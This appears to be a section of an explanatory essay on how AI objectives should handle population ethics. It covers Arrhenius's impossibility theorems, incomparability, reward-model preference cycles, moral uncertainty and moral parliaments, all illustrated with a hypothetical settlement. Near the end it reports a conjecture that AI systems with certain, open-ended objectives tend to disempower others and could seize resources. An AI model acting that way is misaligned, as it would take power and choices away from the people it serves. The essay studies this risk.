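### Later generations who disagree

Later generations have often changed the institutions they inherited, which is evidence that today's objectives may not last. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could deliberately allow such change, but only through chosen processes such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill suggests that major new laws should expire unless people renew them.

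Being able to revise an objective helps more if the population is too small than if it is too large. A civilization that stays small for a thousand years can still expand afterwards and, by Bostrom's argument about delay, loses only a tiny share of its possible future. If it creates vast numbers of lives that it later judges not worth creating, it can stop creating more but can't undo those already lived.

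However, a small civilization can expand later only if the resources are still available and somebody wants to use them. MacAskill worries that people will design their successors, including their own children, to share their values. If they do, there might be no more disagreement about population across a thousand generations than there was in the first.

### If value has an upper limit

On a view that puts a low enough upper limit on value, a civilization loses little by staying small. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with assumed figures, setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. Common-sense utopia then scores 0.8 on two views with an upper limit but only 0.0001 on a view without one.

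Someone who finds these three views equally plausible could average the scores, which gives about 0.53. Common-sense utopia would then be as good as a gamble with a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction. The default would lose nearly half of the value the civilization could have achieved, even though the loss is small on two of the three views.

The average depends on how one puts the views on a common scale, just as a sum of people's utilities does. One method sets the best feasible future to 1 on every view. With that method, if astronomers found that humanity could reach a billion times more resources than they had thought, the view without a limit would have about a billionth of its previous influence on choices about a fixed number of lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd. The methods they consider more plausible give that view more influence,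 which makes the loss from staying small look larger again.

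## Objectives that leave the population question open

A designer who doesn't want to commit permanently to one population view might try to build a system that leaves the question open. Arrhenius's impossibility theorems give another reason to try, because they show that no ranking of populations satisfies certain sets of conditions, even though each condition seems hard to deny. According to Greaves, choosing a population axiology seems to mean choosing which intuition one least minds giving up.

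### A circle of four populations

Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives a very short proof of one of these theorems. It shows that four conditions conflict:

1. Making everyone in a population better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make the outcome worse.
2. Raising enough badly-off people to a common level can outweigh bringing a few well-off people down to it.
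3. If everyone in one population is equally well off, and better off than everyone in another population of the same size, the first population is better.
4. Some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large.

Condition 4 rules out the repugnant conclusion. Suppose a life at welfare 10 is excellent, a life below 2 is barely worth living, and the 100 settlers at 10 are the kind of population condition 4 describes.

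| Outcome | Existing people only | Average | Critical level 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 at 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 800 | 1,000 |
| B: 100 at 11, 99,900 at 1 | 1,100 | 1.01 | −99,000 | 101,000 |
| C: 100,000 at 1.1 | 110 | 1.1 | −90,000 | 110,000 |
| D: 100,000 at 1.2 | 120 | 1.2 | −80,000 | 120,000 |

B is at least as good as A by condition 1. C is at least as good as B by condition 2, and anyone who thinks 99,900 newcomers are too few can choose a larger number. D is better than C by condition 3, so D is better than A. But A is at least as good as D by condition 4.

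Each view breaks the circle by violating one condition. The total view violates condition 4, the average and critical-level views violate condition 1, and the view that counts only existing people violates condition 2.

Some philosophers reject condition 4 because they accept the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore keeps condition 3 and replaces the others with conditions that are harder to reject:

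- Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones can make up for a slight loss to one person.
- Raising enough worse-off people to just below a well-off person's level can make up for lowering her slightly to the same level.
- Some number of terrible lives is so bad that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good.
- Whatever population already exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

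Thomas found a mistake in the proof. His corrected version needs a slightly stronger form of the last condition, in which the number and badness of the terrible lives are fixed before anyone knows which population already exists. He doesn't think this makes the result much easier to accept.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson isn't troubled by the theorems, because most of them assume that gains to happy people can make up for someone else's suffering, and he considers such tradeoffs immoral. His response is consistent, but a system that adopted it would have a definite population view.

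### Why learning the objective doesn't help

Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a complete utility function. He thinks it would be irresponsible to build in one of the unwelcome conclusions while people disagree so much about which to accept. The problem remains if the system is limited to small decisions, since a series of them can violate the same conditions. It also remains if the system learns from human feedback, because people's choices between pairs of outcomes contain the same conflicts.

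This could happen with a reward model. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer B to A, 90% prefer C to B, 90% prefer D to C, and 90% prefer A to D. If the developer collects the same number of answers about each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives all four outcomes the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair.

If the developer instead collects twice as many answers comparing A with D, the model ranks A above D but gets the other three pairs backwards. If the extra answers compare A with B, the model ranks B first and A last. The number of answers per pair, which a developer might choose for convenience, would then determine the system's population view.

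In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester (2019) claim that this kind of theorem doesn't apply if a ranking depends on the mental states of the people who make it. People in a small, happy population may find a crowded one repugnant, while people in the crowded population may find the small one repugnant because reaching it could involve a genocide. But a system that serves one group at one time still has to rank A, B, C and D for that group, so the group must give up at least one of the conditions.

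### Leaving some pairs unranked

Eckersley instead proposes letting the system treat some outcomes as incomparable. Such a ranking still can't satisfy all the conditions, because Arrhenius's theorem doesn't assume that every pair of outcomes can be ranked. But where a condition would rank two outcomes, the system can leave them unranked instead of ranking them the opposite way.

Eckersley proves that the system must leave at least two of the four verdicts in the circle open. If it ranks B at least as high as A, C at least as high as B, and D above C, it must also rank D above A, so it can't leave only that last pair unranked. It could, for example, rank D above C and C at least as high as B, while leaving A unranked against the other three.

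Parfit hoped that gaps like these would block the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius's *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* describes the argument for that conclusion as a series of populations that starts with an excellent one, where each population after it is larger and slightly worse off than the one before. If each is also better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Parfit replied that neighboring populations are only "imprecisely equally good", because having more people conflicts with keeping the best things in life, such as art and deep friendships.

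This relation need not hold between the first and last populations in the series. Einstein might be imprecisely as great as Mozart, and Mozart imprecisely as great as the physicist Niels Bohr, even if Einstein was greater than Bohr. Arrhenius isn't sure the reply always works, because the last population might have just as many of the best things but much more pain.

A designer could build a partial ranking from a range of critical levels, placing one plan above another only if it scores higher at every level in the range. Suppose the range is 0 to 8. Plan 2 beats plan 1 at every level, but plan 4 scores highest at 0, plan 3 at 3 and plan 2 at 8. The system can therefore rule out plan 1 but can't choose among the other three.

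### Acting without a ranking

Eckersley lists several options for a system at this point and accepts that none is ideal. If the system does nothing, the settlement stays at 100 people with welfare 10. This is plan 1, the only plan the system had ruled out. Greaves and Ord (2017) point out in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that inaction counts as an action here, so we can't just wait until the uncertainty is gone. A short delay also affects who exists, because some settlers will become too old to have children, and children conceived later will be different people.

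The system could ask its supervisors, but this gives the decision to people who already exist. They may also be torn, and Eckersley notes that current systems tend to interpret indecision either as no information or as a sign that the options are about equally good.

If the system picks at random, it could replace plan 2 with plan 3, then replace plan 3 with a version of plan 2 in which the newcomers live at 13.9 instead of 14. Neither change goes against its ranking, but the result is worse than the plan it started with. The system can prevent this by keeping a record of the plans it has dropped.

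Treating unranked plans as equally good makes the choice depend on trivial differences. If plans 2, 3 and 4 counted as equal, raising one settler's welfare by 0.1 in plan 4 would be enough to select that plan's city of 100,000.

### An argument against gaps

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue that incomparability conflicts with two plausible principles about gambles. In their basic example, two people could each live as an artist or a banker, and neither life is better, but the two aren't exactly equal. The same argument works if one of the two options is never being born.

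Suppose that adding a person at welfare 3 makes an outcome neither better nor worse than it was, nor equally good, and that this remains true if her life is slightly better. A system must choose between two gambles on a coin flip, and the gambles affect only two possible children, Dina and Emil.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Dina at 3, Emil not born | Dina not born, Emil at 3 |
| Gamble 2 | Dina at 3.1, Emil at 3 | neither born |

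Gamble 1 always leads to one child, while gamble 2 leads to two or none. No outcome of either gamble is better than any outcome of the other, since populations of different sizes are incomparable here. Under a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Negative Dominance, one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Gamble 2 is therefore not better than gamble 1.

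But each child has a 50% chance of existing under either gamble. Gamble 2 gives Dina a better life if she exists and leaves Emil's prospects the same. By their other principle, Personal Good, a gamble is better overall if it improves someone's prospects, worsens nobody's, and leaves everyone's chance of existing unchanged. So Gamble 2 is better, which contradicts the first result.

Tarsney and colleagues think defenders of incomparability would most naturally give up Negative Dominance. A system that uses a range of critical levels also gives it up. At a critical level of c, gamble 1 has an expected score of 3 − c and gamble 2 has 3.05 − c, so gamble 2 is better at every level.

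A weaker form of Negative Dominance allows this. It requires only that, at each level, some outcome of gamble 2 is better than some outcome of gamble 1. The gambles meet this condition because two children are better than one if the level is below 3.1, and none is better than one if it is above 3. Tarsney and colleagues conjecture that the weaker principle avoids the conflict when the number of possible outcomes is finite. But several philosophers who defend incomparability rely on an even stronger form of Negative Dominance, which they would have to give up.

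One could also reject Personal Good. Egalitarians may do so because it ignores how equal the eventual outcome is, and people arguably gain nothing from how their lives might have gone. Tarsney and colleagues also construct a case with infinitely many possible outcomes in which the two principles conflict even if every pair of outcomes is comparable, so at least one needs an exception anyway.

A designer can keep the gaps in the ranking, but the system should calculate each gamble's expected score at every critical level before comparing the gambles. If it compares individual outcomes first, it may miss an option that gives a child a better life without making anyone worse off.

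### Weighting views by probability

A designer could instead let the system assign probabilities to rankings, such as 75% to D being better than A. Eckersley proves that this can't make every violation unlikely either. Any complete ranking breaks at least one of the four links in the circle, so the probabilities of breaking each link add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or more. In a circle of n links, at least one must be 1/n or more.

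Suppose the system gives a 25% chance to each of four rankings, each of which breaks a different link. It is then 75% confident in every link, but each of the four outcomes has a 25% chance of being best. Eckersley suggests that a system could choose the option most likely to be best if its lead is large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision. Here the four options are tied, so the system would have to ask for supervision.

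These probabilities don't reflect how much is at stake on each view. Greaves and Ord examine a rule that accounts for the stakes by multiplying each view's score by the probability that the view is correct, then adding the results to get what they call expected moral value. When populations are large, this rule tends to follow the total view or a critical-level view, even if the system assigns those views low probabilities.

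Suppose the system gives the average view a probability of 80%, and the total view and a critical level of 2 a probability of 10% each. If it uses the settlement scores as they stand, plan 3 gets about 1,075 and plan 2 about 429. Plan 3 wins even though the average view favors plan 2. The other two views together act like a single view with a critical level of 1.

Greaves and Ord give a more realistic example. Suppose humanity will last another million years on average, with seven billion people per century. People alive now could give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. The net benefit on the total view is 99 times as large as the loss on a person-affecting view. The system would therefore accept the sacrifice if the total view were more than about 1% as likely as the person-affecting one.

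On the paper's assumptions, a probability ratio of about one in 100 million would be enough for settling 100,000 planets. Alice's tiny weight on total welfare dominated a compromise in a similar way, but here the weights represent uncertainty about ethics.

These figures apply when a given benefit to someone alive now has the same value under both views. If a designer instead rescales the views to give them equal influence, it is much harder for one view to dominate, though Greaves and Ord find that it still can under some methods.

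Maximizing expected moral value also leads to a version of the repugnant conclusion, with lives barely above the combined critical level. Greaves and Ord compare this to a mugger who promises such an enormous reward for your wallet that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to justify handing it over. They think it may be reasonable to reject the rule in such extreme cases. But they note that people sensibly insure their homes against unlikely disasters, and they don't think anyone should consider the total view as unlikely as the mugger's story. They suggest giving the total view a probability of at least 1%.

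Their analysis leaves out views that treat some populations as incomparable. A designer who uses the rule as they present it therefore has to exclude the partial rankings that might have left the question open.

### Voting among views

In a moral parliament where each ethical view has a fixed number of votes, enormous populations can't give the total view extra influence.

Suppose the settlement's parliament has 30 delegates for existing people's welfare, 25 for the average view, 25 for a critical level of 2 and 20 for the total view. Plan 4 loses to each of the other plans by 80 votes to 20. The other three plans form another circle, since plan 2 beats plan 1 by 70 to 30, plan 3 beats plan 2 by 75 to 25, and plan 1 beats plan 3 by 55 to 45.

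The order of voting therefore decides the result. If the delegates first choose between plans 1 and 2 and then between the winner and plan 3, they get plan 3. If they start with plans 2 and 3 and then consider plan 1, they get plan 1. Letting a randomly drawn delegate decide avoids the circle but gives plan 4 a 20% chance.

Eckersley argues that parliaments don't escape the impossibility theorems, and the designer still has to choose each view's share of the votes. When each delegate has one vote, a slight preference can also cancel a very strong opposing one. If delegates can trade votes to correct this, differences in the stakes affect the outcome again.

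### Stating, reporting and postponing

A designer can state the population assumption in the system's specification, so that others can check and challenge it. For the settlement, an instruction to "add up everyone's lifetime welfare above a level of 3" would select plan 3. The system still depends on that assumption, and the designer must defend a threshold on which there is no consensus.

A system can also report results under several views and let people choose, as some climate economists do with total and average welfare. This works best when the views agree. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* suggests that, given the facts of climate change, all population axiologies might support the same policy.

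However, the designer still chooses which views to include. A report on critical levels from 1 to 5 would show plan 3 winning at every level, while one on levels from 0 to 8 would show three different winners. Reports also take people's time, which makes them impractical for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions about a health budget.

Large irreversible choices, such as creating millions of digital minds, could wait for a later collective decision. The risk is that someone else will make the choice first, or that people will lose the power to make it. Eckersley conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives will generally not try to disempower others, while systems with certain, open-ended objectives almost always will. He doesn't prove this, and a system unsure of its objective could still seize resources that would be useful for any of the objectives it considers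 possible.

Births are irreversible, so the settlement would also need a rule for the meantime, which would affect who gets to vote later. If parents decide for themselves and have 50 children, those children will make up a third of a population of 150. The 900 people whom plan 3 would create get no say unless they already exist when the vote is held.
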